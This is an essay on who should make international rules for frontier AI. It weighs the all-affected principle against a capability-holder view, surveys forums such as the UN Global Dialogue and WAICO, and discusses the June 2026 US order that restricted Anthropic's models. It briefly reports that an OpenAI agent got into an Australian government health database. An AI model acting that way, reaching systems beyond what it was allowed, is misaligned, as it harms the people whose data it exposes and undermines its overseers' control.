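# Who should make the rules for frontier AI: everyone affected, or the states that hold the capability?

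## The membership question and the forums where it arises

Since about 2019, governments have been trying to agree on international rules for artificial intelligence. Some concern everyday uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Others concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the projects that build them. For frontier AI, the dispute over which states should take part in making the rules comes before any dispute about their content.

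The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, which for frontier AI means every state. The capability-holder principle holds that seats should go only to the states whose cooperation a rule needs to work, namely those that control the developers, the chips or the chipmaking machines.

Frontier AI also affects states that don't hold the capability. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and compute is concentrated in few places. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which takes the figures from the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Suppose governments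 wanted a rule that nobody may release a very large model before testing whether it helps people make pathogens. If the United States and China both enforced the rule, it would cover about 90 percent of that computing power. If either refused, the other 191 UN members could not make up for its absence by signing.

Frontier AI also affects countries that have little control over how it is built. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) from the American company OpenAI had got into a government health statistics database (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Australian law does not govern how OpenAI trains its agents in California. Poorer countries have even less control. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes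 states across Africa, Asia and Latin America that have to adopt systems designed by companies elsewhere, often on data that fit local conditions badly. An expert group at the World Internet Conference, a China-based organization, wrote in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that countries acting alone struggle to constrain AI and that none can stay unaffected by it.

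### Voice, vote and obligation

"A seat at the table" can mean a voice (the right to be heard), a vote (the right to decide), or an obligation (the duty to comply with what the body decides). A rule-making body can assign each of these separately.

At the 2026 summit of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, Kenya could speak, but only the seven members could approve or reject a text. France, the host, involved Kenya in the discussions at Évian in June, together with India, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. The G7 leaders then adopted nine declarations.

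Obligation can also be separate from the other two. Under the UN Charter, decisions of the Security Council bind every UN member, although only fifteen states sit on the Council at any time. The Council has only discussed AI so far. In September 2026 it held a briefing, its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

So far, AI diplomacy mostly offers participants a voice. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies, researchers and civil society groups are heard in many forums, while states control the agenda, the negotiation and the follow-up. The states then agree on soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. The states that hold the capability give up little by letting every state speak when the result binds nobody. Membership matters more once a body can oblige a state to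 stop or inspect something.

### The forums in December 2026

No single body makes rules for frontier AI. The ones below matter most for the membership question.

| Forum | Who may join | Who decides | Does anything bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven governments and the EU; the host invites guests | The members | No; a voluntary code and company reporting |
| OECD | States that the existing members admit; others may adhere to its AI principles | Member governments | No; the AI principles are a recommendation |
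| AI summit series | States that the host invites | Each state chooses whether to sign | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | The experts, on findings only | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members; companies and civil society also speak | Member states | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join the founding agreement | Member governments | The agreement itself, for states that ratify it |

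The G7 and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich market economies) are the oldest of these venues. The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019. The G7 followed in 2023 with the Hiroshima AI Process, under which AI developers can follow a voluntary code of conduct and report on how they do so. The standing of the process is uncertain. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Évian summit the next month did not mention the process, as Tanner and colleagues note. The summit attracted more attention for its guests, who included the heads of several AI companies.

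The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. South Korea and France have hosted since, followed by India in February 2026. Each host decides whether to invite China and how much priority to give safety. The series has no fixed membership, which is convenient for the host but makes it a weak basis for any lasting rule.

The two UN bodies are newer. UN members agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly settled the terms by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members and a three-year remit to assess evidence. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the first report because they said these would politicize the panel's work. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the political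 body, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page describes its purpose in terms close to the all-affected principle: governance should reflect the priorities of all nations, "not just the most technologically advanced".

More than twenty UN members did not exercise their right to attend, however. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts nearly 170 states. The United States attended, but at working level.

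The newest forum is China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. By November, 38 countries had signed and China had become the first to ratify, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The foreign ministry's spokesman invited more countries to join and promised to focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the global South.

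It is hard to tell how much WAICO will do. Participants in a July Brookings discussion, summarized without names by Tanner and colleagues, noted that no Western state had signed and saw WAICO as more about optics than clear commitments. A month earlier, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments on operational features such as a budget and voting rules, and gave WAICO one point out of five. The signed agreement has since added some of the missing features.

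In the same coding, bodies that admit members on the basis of shared values, such as the G7 process, concentrate on rights and safety, while those open to any state give more room to development and national sovereignty. Fifteen hand-picked cases that the researchers scored themselves are weak evidence, but the more than 1,500 written submissions made before Geneva fit the pattern. Governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A wider membership would probably change what the rules cover as well as who consents to them.

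Given how compute is distributed, the forums seem oddly matched to the problem. The G7 includes the United States but not China, while WAICO includes China but not the United States. The Global Dialogue includes both among its 193 members but cannot bind either. The two countries also have a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a separate coalition on the chip supply chain.

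The Brookings paper *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and argues that many decentralized efforts suit a fast-moving technology better. If that is right, the membership question may not need the same answer in every forum. Any body that sets binding rules on frontier models would still have to answer it, because its rules could fail if a state that holds the capability were absent, and could be discredited if all the other states and people affected were left out.

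### Seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

The usual evidence that most of the world has been left out is a count in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that the UN Secretary-General had set up the year before. The group took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD AI principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
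- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

It then checked which of the 193 UN members were parties to each, counting a state as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text. Membership of the European Union or the African Union did not count as taking part.

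Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were parties to all seven. Another 118 countries were parties to none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia and Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in the Latin America and the Caribbean group. All 29 states in the Western European and Others group were parties to at least one.

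The first of the two headline figures is less informative than it seems. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, and the G7 has seven member countries, so at most seven countries could have been counted in all seven initiatives. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it should also be read with caution. The Advisory Body left out UN instruments, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which are where the missing states do take part. It also counted endorsements, so a state that signed a text written by other governments was treated the same as the governments that wrote it. The count dates from September 2024, before the Global Dialogue or WAICO existed.

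These figures reflect forums that took their members from older political and economic groupings. People often cite them against rule by the technologically powerful, but the forums did not choose members by AI capability. Italy and Canada score seven out of seven. China, which has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power, cannot reach that score because it belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. A defender of the capability-holder principle could object to these forums almost as strongly as a defender of the all-affected principle.

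### What the Dialogue's co-chairs concluded

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the first Global Dialogue and published their summary on 8 September 2026. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas where they saw views converging. First, AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. Second, divides in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Third, human rights, and above all the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life. Fourth, "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", so cooperation has to grow, with the UN as a distinctive place to convene.

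It's difficult to disagree with any of the four points, which is part of the problem. None of them places a duty on a state that hosts a frontier developer. Even the last, which sounds like an argument for universal membership, is compatible with restricting membership to a few states, because two or five governments might be able to govern frontier AI together even if one cannot govern AI alone.

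The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as the delegations' statements show. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. Only the theme of universal access to the technology looked capable of producing commitments. Many delegations asked for some coordination of regulation, but they offered few ideas about where states might deal with dangers to peace and security.

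The Center on International Cooperation says in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusivity that gives the process its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. When every delegation must accept a text, negotiators tend to drop whatever any of them strongly objects to, and for frontier AI the strongest objections may come from the states whose cooperation matters most. The Center reports that at the Security Council meeting in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that talks between countries about AI must not slide into "global governance".

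The next round is meant to achieve more. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, who took over as co-chairs in October, must hold intergovernmental talks to agree on "common understandings" in priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The co-chairs have one session to do this, because the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more meeting of the Dialogue.

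## The all-affected principle

On 24 September 2026 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the UN General Assembly that because AI will reach all countries, its rules must be ones "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects her statement with those of ten other governments, including South Africa's, which asked for an African stake in the rules. At that session 135 leaders voiced concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in November. Secretary-General António Guterres then urged member states to start discussing a shared framework for managing the risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety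 Framework* (2026).

Mottley's sentence is a government's statement of the all-affected principle. It derives every state's right to shape the rules from the fact that AI will affect every state, and political philosophers disagree about what justifies that step.

### From Roman guardians to Dahl and Goodin

Writers on the principle usually trace it to a Latin maxim, *quod omnes tangit* ("what touches all, all must approve"). The maxim comes from Emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code, where it required only that a court summon all the joint guardians of a child or an incapacitated adult before ending the arrangement. Medieval lawyers read this as a general rule of fair procedure, as Liberty Matters' *Magna Carta* (2015) explains, and used it to justify the power of early parliaments to bind the people they represented. The maxim reached public law through Church law. Condorelli (2013),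 in *Quod omnes tangit, debet ab omnibus approbari*, finds it among the legal rules at the end of a collection by Pope Boniface VIII.

The Roman rule supports the modern principle less than its wording suggests. Luhmann's *Quod Omnes Tangit* (1996) describes it as a rule for relations between guardians, who already held authority. It gave the ward no say, though the ward had more at stake than any guardian. The full Latin text, quoted in Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle*, also requires that the matter touch all *similarly*, a condition that the short form drops. A club of states with frontier developers could cite the original rule as applying only among its own members.

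The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government". Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately listed problems with it. Within one city, schools may matter to some residents and zoning to others, so each question might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might deserve more say. A Latin American friend had told Dahl, half seriously, that people in his country should take part in US elections because the results had such large consequences there.

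Fung and Gray suggest that some of these apparent absurdities may be strengths, now that trade, pollution and climate change cross borders so freely. The philosopher Robert Goodin had already accepted the most startling one in a 2007 paper, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, where he concluded from the principle that almost everybody should, ideally, have a vote almost everywhere.

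### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the principle has three premises:

1. Each person's interests matter equally, wherever that person lives.
2. Decisions often affect the interests of people outside the group that makes them.
3. People can protect their interests better when they have influence over the decisions that affect them.

Therefore everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it.

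Few philosophers reject the first premise, although governments routinely put their own citizens first. The second is an empirical claim, and it has become truer over time. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that voting by territory once made sense because people dealt most often, most deeply and most predictably with those who lived near them. He suggests that before the American fleet arrived in the 1850s, nearly everyone the Japanese government affected lived in Japan. Nearness has since become a poor proxy for such dealings. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health database is a recent example of a decision in one country causing trouble in another.

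The third premise is the weakest. The political theorist Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarize, points out that a vote may do little for a permanent minority such as Navajo voters in the United States, who can be outvoted on anything that matters to them. In a worldwide electorate, many people would also lack the information to vote well. Firm rights might protect them better. A treaty that banned companies from releasing models that help people make pathogens would protect a family in Malawi whether or not Malawi had helped to draft it. Joseph Carens, a theorist of immigration, similarly argues that what a state decides about migrants matters more than who takes part in deciding.

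Somebody still has to work out what the rights should cover, though, and notice when they fail. Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, argues that decision-makers cannot simply imagine how their choices affect distant people and need to hear from them. That seems right for AI, where a drafter in Washington or Beijing may not know which hospitals in Malawi run on old software. But the need for such information supports consulting affected people much more clearly than it supports giving them a vote.

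### Four choices that fix its meaning

Two people can both accept the principle and disagree about almost every real case, because its one-line statement leaves four things open.

People who accept the principle may disagree about how likely an effect has to be. On the strictest reading, only people actually affected by a decision have a claim to a say in it. A looser reading includes people who will probably be affected, and the loosest includes anyone who could possibly be. The choice of reading matters a great deal for frontier AI, because a model that might help someone start a pandemic possibly affects everyone alive, while its actual effects so far may be confined to paying customers.

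They may also disagree about which interests count. Gould restricts the principle to people who are "importantly affected", meaning that a decision seriously threatens their ability to realize their human rights, primarily their basic ones. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, adds that only harms should count, and that some complaints are not harms in the relevant sense. A religious fundamentalist who is distressed by the neighbours' sex lives does not gain a say over them. Likewise, a government that dislikes what another country's chatbots tell that country's own citizens would need a better reason to help regulate those chatbots.

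Writers on the principle also differ about what form of influence affected people should have. Goodin means a vote, possibly through representatives. Gould describes a range from making decision-makers consider outsiders, through forums where outsiders speak, to full and equal participation. Lagerspetz rejects the principle as a basis for voting but accepts that a significant effect on someone's life normally creates a right to be heard. Depending on the setting, that could mean a right to be informed, to be consulted, to appeal or to sue. Mottley's phrase, an "opportunity to shape" the rules, could mean anything from a speaking slot to a vote.

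The last choice is whose decisions the principle covers. Dahl and Goodin apply it to governments. Most other contributors to Fung and Gray's edited book extend it to companies, charities and other organizations. Frontier developers decide what to train and when to release it, so a version that covers only governments would miss many of the decisions that affect people abroad.

Fung and Gray also distinguish modest versions of the principle from ambitious ones. The most modest version treats it as an alarm that calls for someone to investigate when a decision damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it. The UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries were party to none of seven AI initiatives is enough to raise this alarm, but concluding that all 118 should have had votes requires a much more ambitious version.

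### Circles, crowds and outsiders

The oldest difficulty with the all-affected principle is that it is circular. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. Suppose an international fund must give one large block of compute to either a malaria project or a flood-forecasting project. Its choice determines whether the decision changes the prospects of people in malarial regions or those of people on flood plains, so on the strict reading nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over.

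Goodin replies that everyone whom any of the options could affect should be included. People in both regions then get a say, which is surely sensible. But the fund could also have spent the compute on many other things, and people with an interest in those could have gained too. Goodin accepts the conclusion, quoted by Lagerspetz, that nearly all people should, in principle, have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

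Goodin agrees that having all of humanity vote is impractical and proposes that institutions approximate it. Lagerspetz doubts that approximation makes sense here. If all of humanity cannot vote on a question, it doesn't follow that the next-largest group should, since whatever ruled out the first group may also rule out the second. And people took up the principle for help in drawing boundaries between decision-making bodies, but on Goodin's reading there would ideally be no boundaries, so that help has to come from somewhere else.

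This objection is strong against the principle as a general theory of democracy. It is weaker against universal membership in a body that deals only with the gravest dangers of frontier AI, because those dangers plausibly affect everyone. Gould, who is wary of Goodin's reading for ordinary decisions, allows that it might suit truly global concerns such as climate change. The objection still applies fully to rules about AI tutors in schools.

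Gould narrows the principle to vital interests, which avoids the worldwide vote but creates another form of the same circularity. Someone must decide whose vital interests are at stake, and someone must decide who makes that decision. Gould acknowledges that this regress is a problem for any attempt to identify the affected people case by case, and warns that it could reproduce existing power relations. A forum open to all UN members avoids this dispute because its membership is already settled, but it includes states that have little at stake in many of the questions it handles.

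Goodin has argued that including too many people in a decision does no harm, because those with no interest in the result would vote at random. Lagerspetz tests this with a thousand people whom a decision affects and a million whom it does not. On Goodin's reasoning, about 500,000 of the million would vote each way, and the thousand would settle the matter. Lagerspetz answers that real voters with nothing at stake often follow prejudices or mistaken ideas of their interests, so the thousand would govern themselves only when the million happened to let them.

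The arithmetic also supports Goodin less than it seems to. If a million people each vote by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides will typically be near a thousand votes, about the size of the affected group. Even if all thousand affected people voted the same way, they would lose roughly one time in six.

The all-affected principle gives people a say because a decision affects them, so it also gives a reason to exclude those who are unaffected. If two chip-producing states disagreed about how inspectors should enter their factories, most members of a universal forum might have no real interest in the details and vote with their allies. A supporter of the principle could reasonably want a smaller body to decide that question. The same logic suggests that people with more at stake should have more votes, which conflicts with the equality of states in the UN General Assembly.

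### The all-subjected principle

Many critics prefer the narrower all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those whom a decision binds or coerces. Olympe de Gouges relied on this principle during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. It is easier to apply because a law usually identifies the people who must obey it, whereas its effects may take years to emerge.

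Under this test, an international AI treaty among five capability holders would satisfy the principle if those five wrote it, because a treaty normally binds only the states that join it. Other states could be badly affected and still have no claim to a seat. One reason to accept this comes from Stilz, who argues that a people governs itself when it acts on values and priorities its members share, and that giving outsiders influence weakens this self-government. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, took a similar position in September when he defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. The usual reply is that self-government covers a country's own affairs, which don't include a cyberattack on another country's power grid.

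The narrower all-subjected principle can also include people outside the club. Goodin points out that states claim power over foreigners abroad for crimes such as counterfeiting, piracy and terrorism, so the principle would give many of those foreigners a say over those laws. If the five treaty members required every buyer of their chips, anywhere, to accept inspections, data-centre operators in Kenya or Malaysia would have to obey the club's rules and, under the all-subjected principle, would have a claim to help write them.

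Some governments' claims fit neither principle well. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, tied his demand for an African role in AI rules to the continent's critical minerals, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to minerals including cobalt. These claims rest partly on contribution. Laura Valentini, a political philosopher who lived in Britain without a vote in the Brexit referendum, argues that she was owed some influence because she contributed to the country's cooperative arrangements, and that being affected was not enough alone. Contribution could justify a seat for a mining country even if AI affected it no more than its neighbours.

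### Governments as stand-ins for their people

Philosophers apply the all-affected principle to people, while Mottley's sentence is about states. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion. If each country has one vote, a person in Barbados has about 5,000 times the formal voting weight of a person in India.

A government can also hold a seat without conveying its people's views. Lagerspetz argues that representation amounts to participation only where people can authorize their representatives. By that test, citizens who cannot vote out their government get no say through its delegate. Even an elected government may not speak for all its citizens. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that his country would not regulate AI preemptively, and Argentines who wanted strict controls had no other delegate to represent them.

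Governments may also have interests of their own. The political theorist Terry Macdonald, writing about mining and other global supply chains, observes that governments are often more beholden to companies than to their citizens. She proposes letting affected communities bypass the government and help regulate the companies directly. The same problem could arise where a government wants a large data centre and the people living next to it do not.

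It is less clear what could replace governments. Goodin's *Global democracy* (2010) mentions a second UN chamber with seats in proportion to population as an example of the usual ideal, and notes that people dismiss it as wildly unrealistic. He replies that universal suffrage came late within countries, and that the earlier steps included limits on arbitrary rule and ways of holding the sovereign to account. On that view, an assembly of governments could be worth having if it made the states that host frontier developers explain themselves, even though many of its delegates represent their people poorly. Governments also hold information that nobody else has, as Australia did about the breach of its own database.

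People not yet born are harder to include. Decisions about frontier AI could affect them for a very long time, and an irreversible disaster could prevent them from ever existing. The political theorist Ludwig Beckman treats their standing as a question within the all-affected principle. Lagerspetz thinks this is a mistake, because people who do not exist cannot act politically or choose anyone to act for them. A parliament or a UN body could still appoint someone to speak for their interests. Lagerspetz accepts that this might improve its decisions but denies that future people have a right to it. Like the Roman guardian, the appointee would speak for someone who cannot give instructions or object.

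### The model withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both versions, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood it to involve a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

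The US order restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) stressed that it covered close allies such as Britain, Canada and Japan. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and switched both models off for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Americans gained an advantage only on 26 June, when the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again while partners abroad, and some at home, kept waiting. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

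Most users abroad therefore lost access for less than three weeks to a model they had had for only three days, and they kept Anthropic's other models. They might also have benefited, because a dangerous bypass could have led to attacks on people in any country. Anthropic's later tests found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the danger was probably small, but nobody abroad could have known that on 12 June.

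| Version of the principle | Who abroad had a claim | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effects, any interest, a vote | Users who lost access | A vote for people whom nobody could identify until the order took effect |
| Possible effects, any interest, a vote | Nearly everyone | A worldwide vote, or some workable substitute |
| Serious effects on basic human rights, input | People whom a serious cyberattack could endanger; few ordinary users | A way for them to put their case before the decision |
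| Significant effects, a right to be heard | Users and security partners with significant losses | Notice, reasons and a route of appeal |
| Subjection to the order | On a strict reading, nobody | Nothing, because the order commanded Anthropic and not its users |

Extending the principle to companies would let people abroad object to more decisions. If it covered only governments, they could object to the order of 12 June but not to the release of 9 June, which was Anthropic's decision and may have mattered more to their safety. A foreign public body did have some input into that release, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards. Under the all-subjected principle, the strongest claims belong to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, who live under American law but cannot vote for the government that makes it.

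The versions of the principle that demand a vote fail this test. A government that believes a model is dangerous cannot poll the world, or even the General Assembly, before acting. A right to be heard is more realistic, because the hearing can follow the emergency measure by a few days. Foreign users got no such hearing. Bove (2026) reports that when access returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. No procedure existed for checking whether other countries' interests coincided with American ones, though he may well have thought they did.

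Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Goodin argues that people who keep affecting one another do better with standing rules than with a fresh negotiation each time. Governments could agree in advance on when a state may cut off foreign users, how soon it must give reasons and who may appeal. Every affected state could help write these rules without slowing anyone down in an emergency. The main duties would still fall on the few states that host frontier developers, and the rules would have no effect without their agreement.

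## Equal or proportional voice for states affected to different degrees

If governments wrote standing rules on when a state may cut off foreign users of an AI model, a country whose hospitals rely on an American model would have much more to lose from a bad rule than a country that hardly uses such models. If being affected by a decision gives a country a say in it, being more affected may give it a larger say. The UN General Assembly instead gives each member one vote, whatever the subject.

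### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to their interests, so feeling strongly about it is not enough. On this view, "one person, one vote" suits national elections only because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. Where stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake overrule people with a lot at stake, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard as disrespectful. The principle determines both who may vote and how much each vote counts, since someone with no stake gets no vote.

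Mark Warren, a contributor to Fung and Gray's book, also favours proportionality but counts fewer interests. He holds that the strength of a person's claim to be included depends on how much a decision affects their essential interests in self-determination and self-development.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey support their principle with a short theorem. Take two options, x and y, and let I(x) stand for how well a person's interests fare under x. Give each person a vote with the weight

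|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where f is a function that can make a gain count for more when it goes to someone badly off. If everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests, the winner is always the option with the higher total of f(I) across all the voters. The reason is simple. The votes for x add up to what its supporters would gain from it, and the votes against add up to what its opponents would lose, so x wins only when the gains are larger. Ordinary majorities can go round in circles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, but these weighted majorities cannot.

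Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a forum that could measure stakes this precisely would still need a vote to identify the best option, because knowing how much a decision matters to someone does not reveal which option that person prefers. A forum might know that a rule on AI diagnosis matters a great deal to Kenya without knowing whether Kenya wants it.

The theorem, however, requires measuring everyone's interests on a single scale and recalculating the weights for every pair of options. A country would have no fixed number of votes, because its stake in choosing between a strict testing rule and a loose one could differ from its stake in choosing between a loose rule and none.

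Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give experts extra votes. Experts may persuade others, but knowing more doesn't entitle them to decide for people with different interests. A state that hosts frontier developers could therefore gain influence by explaining the technology well, but its expertise wouldn't earn it more votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also count threats and bribes as part of a participant's power and give it fewer votes as a result, though they admit that nobody could adjust votes so finely in practice.

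Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue for a similar rule based on the value of personal autonomy. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who don't. Every proposal fails by two to one if votes are equal, but all three pass if votes are proportional to stakes, so each person gets what matters most to them.

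Angell and Huseby disagree with Brighouse and Fleurbaey about the function f. People disagree about how much priority the worst-off should have, and a voting rule that fixes the answer in advance takes that question away from the voters. This would be a serious problem among governments, which disagree about economic justice at least as much as citizens do. Angell and Huseby also say that Brighouse and Fleurbaey must give two equally well-off people equal votes even if the decision hardly affects one of them. This seems to be a misreading, because the weights in the theorem depend on how much the choice changes each person's situation, so the person it hardly affects would get a very small vote.

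### An example with five states

Suppose five states must decide whether AI companies may withdraw a model from a country without notice. State A runs its hospitals on foreign models and has a stake of 50, on some agreed scale. B has a stake of 20, while C, D and E have stakes of 10 each. A and B want companies to give notice. The other three would rather forgo notice and pay slightly lower prices.

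Suppose states A and B hold 70 percent of the stakes and vote against C, D and E, which hold the other 30 percent. C, D and E win by three to two if each state has one vote, but lose by 70 to 30 if votes are proportional to stakes.

Proportional votes also let A block any proposal alone, because the other four states have exactly 50 votes between them and a majority needs more than 50. A cannot pass a proposal alone, but it can with the support of any one of the other four. B therefore has no more power with 20 votes than C has with 10. One can check this by listing every possible coalition and counting, for each state, how many winning coalitions would lose if it left. The lawyer John Banzhaf devised this measure of voting power in the 1960s.

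| State | Stake and votes | Share of voting power, simple majority | Share of voting power, two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 79% | 55% |
| B | 20 | 5% | 18% |
| C, D and E | 10 each | 5% each | 9% each |

With a simple majority, A has half the stakes and almost four-fifths of the power. A two-thirds majority brings power close to stakes, but it makes decisions harder to pass, and A keeps its veto.

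Brighouse and Fleurbaey recognize that a voter's share of the votes can differ from its share of voting power. They recommend making votes, not voting power, proportional to stakes, because the theorem requires it, and note that the difference becomes unimportant in large electorates. It would matter in a body of five or ten states, where a government whose stake doubled could get twice the votes but no more voting power. That might annoy a government that had accepted proportional votes because they reflected its stake.

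Fung and Gray describe a simpler version of the all-affected principle, in which everyone whose interests are affected above some threshold gets an equal vote. In the example, a threshold of 5 would include all five states and again put the least affected in control. A threshold of 15 would include only A and B, with one vote each, and they would deadlock whenever they disagreed. States would then argue mostly about where to set the threshold.

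### The case for equal votes

The UN Charter bases the organization on the sovereign equality of its members. Their equality is one of legal standing and does not depend on their having equal stakes in an issue. It protects small states in particular, because a majority cannot reduce a country's vote by deciding that the matter hardly concerns it.

Equal votes for states can give small populations disproportionate power, though. The UN General Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority, and WFM Canada (2017), which campaigns for a stronger UN, pointed out that the 65 least populous members, with about 1 percent of the world's people, could block a decision.

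Democratic theory also supports equality between states less than one might expect. Lagerspetz describes equal votes for citizens as close to absolute in modern democracies, but he thinks a claim to equal power makes sense only within a modern state. He sees nothing wrong with international organizations, companies and universities consulting the people they affect without giving them equal power, as they often do. His argument supports equal votes for Kenyans in a Kenyan election, but it doesn't show that Kenya and Monaco should have equal votes on AI.

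Defenders of equality can draw more support from Lagerspetz's history of unequal votes. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, a voter could once have from 1 to 100 votes, depending on the tax they paid. Prussia divided voters into three classes by tax, and each class chose a third of the electors, so the two richer classes could dominate even though they made up only 13 to 20 percent of adult men. Supporters of these systems argued that people with more property had more at stake. Lagerspetz calls the systems instruments of class domination but finds this argument consistent with basing votes on interests.

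The United States could similarly argue that its companies have the most money in frontier AI and so the most to lose from regulation. Angell and Huseby argue, however, that the strength of an interest need not match the amount of money at stake, and that a few poor people who would lose a place central to their way of life may have a stronger claim than a billionaire who would lose an investment. That seems right, but it means someone has to judge the stakes, since money alone doesn't measure them.

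Governments would probably not agree on that judgment. Lagerspetz argues that before anyone can assign weighted votes, people must agree on what the issue is, which interests it affects, how much it affects them, and how to balance them fairly. Political disputes are mostly about these things. A government that thinks loss of control over advanced AI systems is a fantasy will put every country's stake in preventing it near zero, while one that takes the danger seriously will put every stake very high. These governments would have to settle much of their dispute about AI risk before they could count votes on it.

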